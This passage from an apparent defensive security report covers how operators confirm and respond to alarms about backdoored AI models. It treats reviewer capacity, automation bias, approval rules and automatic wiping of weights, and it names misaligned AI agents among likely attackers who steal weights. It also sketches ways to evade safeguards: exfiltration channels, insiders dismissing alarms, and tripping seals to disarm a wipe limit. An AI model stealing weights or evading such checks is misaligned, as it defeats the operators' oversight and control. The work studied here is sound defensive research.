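An operator who doesn't trust a detector to trigger a severe response can require an engineer to confirm each alarm first. The engineer acts as a second detector, with a detection rate (the share of true alarms they confirm) and a false-positive rate (the share of false alarms they confirm). Unlike software, an engineer may take hours to decide and can handle only a limited number of alarms.

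In the collection of 100,000 models, the scanner with a 1% false-positive rate raised 88 true alarms and 999 false ones. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones (invented rates). That leaves 79 true alarms and 100 false ones, so precision rises from 8% to 44%, which is still far below the 91% threshold for wiping.

The work could also take years. If checking a model thoroughly takes eight hours (another invented figure), 1,000 false alarms take 8,000 hours, or about four working years. One engineer checking 250 models a year would be 837 alarms behind after the first year, and the last clean model in the queue would wait more than four years for its release.

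Reviewers' capacity therefore limits the acceptable false-positive rate, whatever the consequences of each response. If the operator scans the collection once a year, one reviewer has time for 88 true alarms and 162 false ones, so the false-positive rate can be no higher than about 0.16%. Faster checks would raise this limit, but the five minutes per alarm that Erbacher assumed for network alerts is probably too little to investigate a language model. Designers of security software often ignore this constraint. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 systems for analysing attacks and found only one that took the analyst's time into account.

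### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, built a web application called Cry Wolf to test whether frequent false alarms make analysts perform worse. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) is the published account of the experiment. The 52 volunteers, mostly students, played junior security analysts and each judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", meaning logins to one account from two distant cities within a short time. Some alarms had innocent causes, such as a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another city.

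Participants had to decide whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for the other. Participants did not know the false-alarm rate or whether their answers were right. The analysis covers 51 people and excludes one who failed an attention check.

In the group with fewer false alarms, 80% of the median participant's escalations were correct, compared with 33% in the group with more false alarms. The group with more false alarms also took about 40% longer. The share of true alarms that participants escalated did not differ significantly between the groups, with medians of 83% and 86%.

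The rarity of true alarms can explain the whole drop in precision, so the drop doesn't show that false alarms impaired anyone's judgement. Both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly. The average scores imply that the first group escalated about 28% of its false alarms and the second about 23%. If the first group had kept its error rates but faced 43 false alarms and seven true ones, its precision would have been about 31%.

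The evidence on missed alarms is less reliable because the two accounts disagree. Roden's thesis reports a false-alarm rate of 96% for the second group, with only two true alarms, nearly all of which the group caught. The published paper reports seven true alarms and an average detection rate of 69%, though the average task times are identical in both. An hour-long experiment also can't measure fatigue that builds up over months.

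Other research suggests that people do miss more attacks when attacks are rare. Roden describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 30 people each examined 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group, and accuracy was lowest in the 1% group. Real analysts may face much lower rates. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. The survey lists declining accuracy during a shift as a sign of alert fatigue.

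An operator could counter this by adding deliberately poisoned models to the review queue. Reviewers would then see true alarms more often, and the operator could measure how many they miss. There is some evidence that seeing more true alarms helps. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* summarises an earlier experiment in which people trained with 52% true alarms later made fewer errors of both kinds than people trained with 12%.

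### Reviewers who follow the software

Reviewers can also trust a detector too much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People with this bias may act on wrong advice or, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes, overlook problems the software did not flag.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured both errors among 167 professional security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent in the trial. The agent judges whether emails that employees report are malicious. One group of analysts saw its verdicts and reasons, while a control group worked without it. The agent had made no mistakes on the test emails, so Bono gave some of them false verdicts with plausible explanations.

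When the agent wrongly called a malicious email clean, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. When the agent wrongly called a clean email malicious, analysts made the same mistake 54% of the time, compared with 48% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's malicious verdicts. They still confirmed more than half of the false ones, perhaps because the emails were hard to judge.

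The table applies error rates from both experiments to the scanner's 1,087 alarms. People may judge AI models more or less accurately than they judge logins or emails, so the figures only illustrate how much review might help.

| Reviewer's error rates | True alarms confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| Bono's analysts, who saw the agent's verdicts | 77 | 539 | 13% |
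| Cry Wolf participants with 86% false alarms | 61 | 230 | 21% |
| Invented reviewer (90% and 10%) | 79 | 100 | 44% |

Bono recommends that analysts review only the emails the agent flags, because analysts tend to agree with the agent when it calls an email clean. An operator worried about a skilled attacker could instead give reviewers a random sample of the models the scanner has passed, without telling them the scanner's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on an AI system's advice if they have to decide before seeing it.

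Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was weaker when experts did their usual work, and many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to be careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public did. But expertise does not fully protect against automation bias, since Bono's participants were also professionals.

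Security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) worried more about relying too much on language models than about the models inventing facts. One wanted the models to err towards false alarms, because a person can discard a false alarm but a missed attack may be very expensive. This is sensible only if reviewers have time to check the extra alarms.

### Evidence a reviewer can check

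People are more likely to correct software's mistakes if checking its output is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

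A reconstructed trigger is easy to check, because the reviewer can try it on an isolated copy of the model. Trying it on the base model as well helps show whether the behaviour came from later training. Neither test depends on the scanner's score. If the trigger works, the reviewer knows that the behaviour exists, but may still have to find out whether it is an attack, a natural trojan or the developer's own fingerprint.

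Other alarms can come with evidence that a person can examine. After a failed integrity check, an engineer can recompute the hash and ask whether a colleague installed a new version. If a tool has traced a backdoor to particular training files, the engineer can read those files.

A reviewer who sees only an anomaly score has nothing comparable to test. Repeating a fixed scan won't help, so the reviewer can only decide whether the score is high enough, which software could do with a second threshold. The reviewer's agreement therefore adds no evidence beyond the score.

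*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites experimental findings suggesting that operators respond to alarms about as often as they believe the alarms are true. Operators who can't check alarms tend to accept them all or ignore them all. A reviewer who knows that 8% of alarms are true and confirms a random 8% of all alarms would confirm 7 true alarms and 80 false ones. Precision would still be 8%, and 81 of the 88 poisoned models would go back into service.

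A low alarm rate does not solve this problem. *After the Breach* describes a test of three intrusion detectors in which only one raised few enough alarms to be practical. That detector marked its entire record of a computer's activity as malicious, so the analyst could not see which part had caused the alarm.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that a university's security analysts used an AI assistant much more after it began to include evidence they could check. At first, the assistant reported its findings in text, and analysts used it on only three of the study's tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers, who had built the assistant, then added screenshots of the original sources, which its language model could not have invented. Over the next two months, analysts used it on 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of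 them. Three tickets are too few for a firm comparison, and the study measured whether analysts used the assistant's work, not whether their verdicts were right.

### Arguments for and against waiting

The best argument for human review is that people have information the detector lacks. Banstola and colleagues found that, of the 40 alerts the assistant had called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of these involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is normal at a university where students run their own devices. Similarly, an engineer reviewing a flagged model might know that a colleague updated it the night before. Sommestad and Hunstad (2013), in *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, tested the value of such knowledge by attacking five computer networks over four days. An administrator's review significantly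 increased the share of alarms that were true, without significantly reducing the chance of detecting an attack.

An operator could write some of this knowledge into the software, for instance by giving it a list of every planned update. But an attacker who learns that the software ignores a certain kind of tunnel can use that kind, and analysts who dismiss such alerts out of habit may miss the attack too.

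Review also makes a named person accountable for the decision. This has little value if that person has only a minute for each alarm, and the written record may omit their doubts. In 26 of the 108 tickets that Banstola and colleagues studied, the analyst deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. The log should therefore keep both the detector's original output and the reviewer's reasons.

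The main argument against waiting for confirmation is that a poisoned model can do harm in the meantime. In the running example, immediately quarantining every flagged model prevents 8,800 units of loss and causes 999. A perfect reviewer who checked each flag before quarantine could prevent only those 999 units. Waiting is therefore worse if more than about 11% of the preventable loss occurs before the reviewer answers. A tired reviewer would prevent less, which strengthens the case against waiting.

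The reviewer might also be the attacker. An insider who can change a model's files may also have permission to dismiss alarms about it, or could confirm a false alarm so that the operator wipes a working model. The operator can reduce this risk by choosing reviewers who cannot change the model. Automatic quarantine also helps, because an insider then has to release the tampered model openly instead of just ignoring the alarm.

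If the reviewer uses an AI assistant, that assistant is another possible point of attack. Participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* pointed out that a language model built into security work is itself a highly privileged target. The suspect model should not write the summary the reviewer reads, and it may be wise to avoid other models from the same supplier.

### Approval rules and defaults

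The software can wait for one reviewer to approve an action, or it can act immediately and let the reviewer reverse the action. If the reviewer is slow, waiting leaves poisoned models running, while acting first keeps clean models out of service. Acting first is usually better for quarantine, because a false quarantine does much less harm than a missed backdoor. It does not work for wiping, which nobody can reverse.

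Two-person approval makes false confirmations rarer. If two reviewers each confirm 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, and their errors are independent, both confirm 81% of true alarms and 1% of false ones. If the second reviewer signs whatever the first decided, the rates remain 90% and 10%. The reviewers should therefore examine the evidence separately and record their verdicts before they talk.

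Requiring two approvals also lets either person block an action. Blocking a wipe does limited harm, since the model stays in quarantine. But if a release needs only one approval, an insider who tampered with the model could approve its release alone. If the operator suspects an insider, a release should also need two people.

Every rule needs a default action for when nobody answers the confirmation request. There seem to be no published tests of such defaults, so those in the table are based on the consequences discussed earlier.

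| Response | Who decides | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw permissions or quarantine | Software acts; one person can reverse it | The restriction stays, and the software calls another engineer |
| Restore an earlier version | Software acts and keeps the suspect weights; one person can reverse it | The earlier version stays in service |
| Return a quarantined model to service after a confirmed alarm | One person, or two if the operator suspects an insider | The model stays in quarantine |
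| Wipe | Two people, separately | The model stays in quarantine, and the software deletes nothing |

If the reviewer does not respond, the default is to take a reversible step, because a person can correct a false alarm later, but not an irreversible one. When people depend on a model for safety, the operator needs a working substitute before adopting automatic quarantine, because a reviewer's failure to respond could otherwise cause a long outage.

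Analysts may not like these mixed arrangements. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be either fully manual or fully automated. The survey does not show which arrangement makes fewer errors. The researchers advise introducing automation gradually.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

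Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (INNOQ, *Article 14*). These people must be able to stop the system safely, and the provider must enable them to stay aware of automation bias. The article does not require a person to approve every automatic quarantine or set an error rate for reviewers.

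According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a data-protection consultancy, the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately verify each identification made by certain biometric systems before anybody acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding assistant would probably not qualify, but a model that screens job applicants could.

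These duties are not yet in force. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Telling reviewers about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft and finds that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

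## When should a system be wiped without waiting for a person?

If nobody answers a request to confirm a wipe, the safest default is usually to keep the model in quarantine and delete nothing. But quarantine can fail, for instance if someone has stolen the machine. Whether software should then wipe without confirmation depends largely on what it would delete and whether the owner could restore it.

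### What a wipe can delete

| What the software deletes | What this prevents | What survives | How the owner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running copy in a machine's memory | Further use of the model on that machine | The stored weights | Start the model again |
| The decryption keys on one device | Anyone reading the encrypted weights stored there | The encrypted files, and any copy that somebody has already decrypted | Reload the key from a separate holder |
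| Every stored copy of the weights | Later theft from the owner's systems | Copies that have already left | Train the model again |
| Logs and training records | Nothing that the model does | The model and any backdoor in it | No way back |

Deleting an encryption key is much faster than deleting a model's weights, because a typical key is 32 bytes long and the weights of a large model may fill a terabyte. Software can overwrite the key in a fraction of a second, which makes the weights unreadable to anyone without another copy of it. This works only if the weights are encrypted wherever the owner stores them. While the model runs, its weights are also held unencrypted in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing, so the software has to clear that memory too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting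 the most capable state attackers, calls for tamper protection on the parts of the chip where data exists unencrypted.

Logs and training records don't belong in any automatic wipe. Deleting them removes no threat, and without them nobody can trace poisoned data.

### Backups and split keys

In the running example, wiping a clean model caused 1,000 units more loss than quarantining it, which put the threshold for wiping at 91%. Suppose an offline backup turns that permanent loss into an outage that counts as a loss of 10 units (an invented figure). The threshold drops to 10/110, or 9%, and the highest tolerable false-positive rate rises a hundredfold, from 0.0088% to 0.88%, a far larger gain than any improvement to the detector offers.

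The backup has to work, though. If 1 restoration in 20 fails and the model is permanently lost, the average loss from a needless wipe is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5 units, and the threshold rises back to 37%. An owner can learn the failure rate only by practising restorations. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guidance, advises checking backups for corruption and signs of compromise before using them. A backup that the wiping software can reach is of little use, because the same fault or intruder could delete both copies.

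Every backup is another copy of the model that could be stolen. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training, are both the means of recovery and a portable copy of the model. It finds that existing standards do not adequately cover how to protect them. Encrypting the backup helps, but the owner must then protect the key from both loss and theft.

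One solution is to split the key among several people so that, for example, any three of five can recover it. Software picks a random parabola whose value at zero is the key and gives each person one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, but two reveal nothing about the key because the scheme uses modular arithmetic. If each person has an independent 5% chance of losing their share (again an invented figure), the chance that at least three lose theirs, and the owner loses the key, is 0.12%. Likewise, if each person has a 5% chance of handing their share to a thief, the thief has a 0.12% chance of getting enough shares. With a single key holder, both risks would be 5%.

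A backup made after the suspected poisoning can still preserve evidence and restore a system wiped because of a false alarm, but nobody should put it into service if the poisoning was real.

### The case for wiping at once

Automatic wiping is easiest to defend when somebody is stealing the weights. According to RAND, a research organisation, a thief who obtains them can abuse them almost without restraint. The theft may also be hard to interrupt, because an operator who cuts the main connection may leave another open. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes attackers moving weight files out through a data centre's main network, the separate network for managing machines, or covert channels.

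A thief may finish copying a model's weights before anyone can respond. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and an engineer woken at three in the morning may need that long to log in. If software wipes the weights after four minutes, the thief has about 30% of the file, which is probably worth far less than the whole. If the thief is copying encrypted files, deleting the keys can help even after the copying has finished, provided the thief has not also taken the keys.

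Asking a person may not be safe either. Banerjee and Aarne count insiders and misaligned AI agents among the likely attackers, alongside states and terrorist groups. An intruder may also control the account through which an honest engineer would answer. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, but then one insider can prevent a wipe by not answering, unless the system wipes automatically.

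The same draft standard calls for a less drastic way to gain time, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the areas that hold weights. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, the terabyte would take more than eleven days to copy. An operator with such a limit can let a person decide how to respond to most thefts over the network. The limit does not help against someone who removes the hardware, because a quarantine command cannot reach a disconnected machine.

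### The case against it

A false alarm could destroy an expensive model. IAPS estimates that the most advanced ones take investments of hundreds of millions of dollars. Backups reduce that loss, but an outage in a large data centre is expensive too. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment, even before anyone considers deletion.

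Wiping a system cannot recover a usable copy of the model that a thief has already taken. If the owner has no backup, wiping leaves only the thief with a working model. The benefit of wiping therefore shrinks as a theft proceeds, while the harm from a needless wipe stays the same.

Some attackers would welcome the deletion. Thiergart and colleagues expect hostile states to want either to acquire advanced models or to keep rivals from having them. A state with the second aim would only need to provoke a false alarm that triggers the deletion.

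Wiping a system can also destroy evidence. Nelson and colleagues treat data collected during an incident as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution, and recommend preserving its integrity and a record of where it came from. Investigators need it to establish what happened and why, and to look for the same signs on other systems. Nelson and colleagues warn that if this search is superficial, the incident may continue elsewhere without the organisation's knowledge. Once a model is wiped, investigators can't examine it to learn what to search for. An unexplained intrusion can also recur, since the replacement may have the same weakness.

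The guidance suggests that organisations consider automating some containment, such as quarantining malware or halting an infected program, and some "eradication", which includes deleting malware. It also recommends letting staff choose these actions manually, and considering known false positives before declaring an incident. Automatic deletion suits malware because malware has no value to the victim, but a model that might be poisoned is usually also a working product.

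An operator can preserve much of the evidence in advance by continuously sending logs to storage that the affected machine can't alter. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that a European specification calls for secure storage of AI logs for forensic analysis, along with backup and recovery. Keeping an encrypted copy of the weights, with a split key, lets investigators repeat a scan months later. The machine's memory at the moment of the alarm is harder to save because copying it takes time that an urgent wipe may not allow.

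### Security hardware that erases its own keys

Automatic wiping is already normal in hardware security modules, devices that store cryptographic keys and use them without revealing them. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such equipment, has four security levels. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that Level 3 requires a strong enclosure that detects tampering at removable covers and doors. If the module detects tampering, it should immediately erase all its unprotected keys and other sensitive parameters, which is called zeroization. Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure.

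*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how such an enclosure can work. A thin conductor winds through the walls, and a circuit continuously measures the conductor's electrical properties. Drilling through a wall breaks or disturbs the conductor, which changes the measurement. Other sensors can detect abnormal voltage, temperature, radiation or laser light, and a battery keeps everything running if somebody cuts the power. The system can respond within milliseconds, which leaves no time to consult anyone.

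This design is reasonable because the attacker may physically possess the device, while a careful owner has another copy of the keys. Few events other than an attack would pierce a wall. False alarms can still occur, though, because a technician may open a cover without following the procedure or a cooling system may fail.

Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* shows how a manufacturer can allow for accidental triggers. In the module it describes, abnormal voltage, abnormal temperature or interference with the chassis destroys a key that provides an extra layer of encryption. A reboot normally restores this key. A signal to decommission the module, or three failed logins by its security officer, destroys the main key, and the owner must then restore the contents from a backup. The sensors most likely to be set off by ordinary faults therefore cause only an outage.

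The three failed logins are a weak point in this arrangement. If a security officer mistyped the password 1 time in 20 and each attempt were independent, three failures in a row would happen 1 time in 8,000. But an officer who misremembers the password will fail every time, and anyone else who can reach the login can fail three times on purpose.

Nobody appears to have published how often security modules erase themselves by accident, so owners have to keep their own count. The rate may also change as the hardware ages. Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *NonSense* that readings from anti-tamper sensors on programmable chips drift with age and vary with temperature. A threshold set on a new device at room temperature may therefore have different error rates a year later in a hot data centre, which a maker that tests only new devices could miss.

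### Tamper response in AI chips

Several recent proposals would give AI accelerators similar protection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists responses ranging from deleting the key needed to start a chip to physically destroying the chip, for example by igniting a layer of flammable material.

Petrie and Aarne say the right response depends on what the protection is for. If it is meant to protect secrets, the chip need only delete its data and keys and report the tampering, so that nobody returns a compromised chip to service. Under an international agreement, however, the chip may have to enforce its owner's promise about how it will be used. Tampering should then disable the chip permanently, because the suspected attacker is the owner. The main protection against false alarms is a backup key, but the owner can't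 be given one because they could use it to break the promise. A false alarm would therefore permanently disable the chip.

Some agreements need only a milder response. Petrie and Aarne say that a seal that only reveals tampering is enough for checking how a chip was used in the past. A false alarm would then lead to an inspection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip could instead reset its usage counter when it detects an electrical glitch meant to bypass its security. The chip would presumably stop until it received a new licence, so a false trigger would cause a delay.

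These proposals give no acceptable rate of false triggers. Petrie and Aarne include "infrequent false positives" among 25 design goals but give no number. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts could interfere with training, and that even a low rate per chip could cause real difficulties in a cluster of thousands.

A developer can roughly estimate the highest acceptable rate of false triggers from the number of chips it is willing to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with 100,000 chips accepts losing one a month to false triggers. That is 12 per 100,000 chips a year, or about one false trigger per 8,300 years of chip operation. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, a manufacturer would have to run about 25,000 chips for a year without a false trigger. It could do this safely by installing the sensors but leaving the destructive part disconnected. The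 test should include old chips and hot ones, given what Cetin and colleagues found.

The size of the enclosure also matters. One seal might protect a single chip or a rack of 72. If a rack's seal tripped as often as a single chip's, the average number of chips lost would be the same, but the developer would lose them 72 at a time. Larger enclosures are also harder to leave sealed, since some component inside is more likely to need repair.

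### The McAfee update of April 2010

A mistaken automatic response can spread, as an incident in ordinary computer security shows. On 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee released a faulty update to the virus definitions that its antivirus software uses to recognise malware. According to *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, the software then misidentified svchost.exe as a virus on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Windows needs that file to run many of its background services.

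The software blocked and quarantined the file without asking anyone, which made the computer shut down and sometimes crash, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that some machines were restarting repeatedly and others had lost their network connection. McAfee acknowledged that the error had affected "a number of customers". A thread on its support forum drew more than 27,000 views that day, though views are a poor guide to the number of computers affected.

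DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* says that the central management tool that companies used to distribute definitions seemed to have spread the bad file faster. The same tool could not deliver the correction because the affected computers were no longer on the network.

6abc's *McAfee issues manual fix* reproduced McAfee's repair instructions, which relied on spare copies of svchost.exe. A repair program suppressed the false detection and looked for the file first in a Windows cache, then among the service-pack files, and finally in the antivirus program's quarantine. After the program put the file back, someone had to restart the computer. If the antivirus program had erased the file instead of quarantining it, there would have been no copy in quarantine to restore.

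The false alarms on different computers were not independent, because each computer applied the same mistaken rule to the same file. A faulty update to a model scanner could similarly cause it to flag every model adapted from one popular base model within hours. New versions of a detector should therefore only log their alarms at first, then trigger automatic responses on a few machines before the rest.

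A limit on the number of automatic wipes also helps. Suppose each of 10,000 devices triggers falsely once in 100 years on average (an invented rate). If the triggers are independent, five or more on the same day should happen about once in 270 years. A fifth alarm in one day almost certainly has a common cause, such as a bad update, so the software should stop wiping and call an engineer. With sealed hardware, however, an attacker could trip five seals to disarm the others.

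The incident also shows that quarantine can be hard to reverse if it disables something needed for the repair. The channel for cancelling a response should work even when the affected system does not.

### Conditions for an automatic wipe

Compared with quarantining the system and letting a person decide later, an immediate wipe gains only the harm that quarantine would fail to stop, that would occur before the person answered, and that the wipe can still prevent. Let *V* be the total loss from a successful attack, *u* the probability that quarantine fails, *w* the probability that the harm is done before anyone answers, and *e* the probability that the wipe works in time, with each probability taken given the ones before it. Then

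*L* = *V* × *u* × *w* × *e*

The threshold is still *K* / (*K* + *L*), where *K* is the harm from a needless wipe, including failed restorations. If any of the three probabilities is close to zero, *L* can be small even when *V* is very large.

Together with the risks described above, this gives a list of conditions:

- Quarantine, or cutting the connection, would probably fail.
- The harm would probably be complete before a person could answer, and the wipe can stop it.
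- The software deletes only running copies and keys on the affected device, and the owner has a tested way to restore them that the software cannot reach.
- The logs are already somewhere else.
- Nobody can set off the alarm merely by sending the system a request.
- A mass false alarm would either stop at a fixed limit or cause an outage that the owner can afford.
- The probability that the alarm is true exceeds the threshold even with the lowest plausible base rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate.

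A failed seal on a security module can meet them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that theft of the weights would cause a loss of 100,000 units, and that *u*, *w* and *e* are each 90% because the thief would have the device in hand. *L* is then 72,900. If the owner can reload the keys at a cost of 10 units, the threshold is 0.014%. Suppose also that thieves attack 1 device in 10,000 each year, that the seal detects 90% of attacks, and that 1 device in 100 has a false alarm each year. About 0.9% of alarms are then true, which is more than sixty times the threshold. Across 10,000 such devices, about 100 needless erasures a year would cost 1,000 units, while erasures after true alarms would save about 65,600 units on average.

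This result depends on having a spare key. If the module held the only copy of the key and a needless erasure caused a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold would be 1.4%, and the same seal would do more harm than good.

The scanner alarm from the running example does not meet the conditions. It is 8% likely to be true, and wiping prevents only 100 units more harm than quarantine. If a tenth of that harm would occur before an engineer answered (another invented figure), wiping immediately instead of waiting would prevent 10 units. To justify that, the alarm would have to be at least 50% likely to be true with a good backup that costs 10 units to restore, and 99% without a good backup.

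A better scanner could pass the 50% mark, but the operator would gain little. Even if 90% of its alarms were true, wiping immediately would save an average of only 8 units per alarm over waiting. Moving the quarantined file to storage from which no production machine can load it would probably be cheaper, and would remove most of the reason for wiping. If somebody is also copying the weights out of the building, the case for wiping has to rest on the theft alarm, which has its own error rates.
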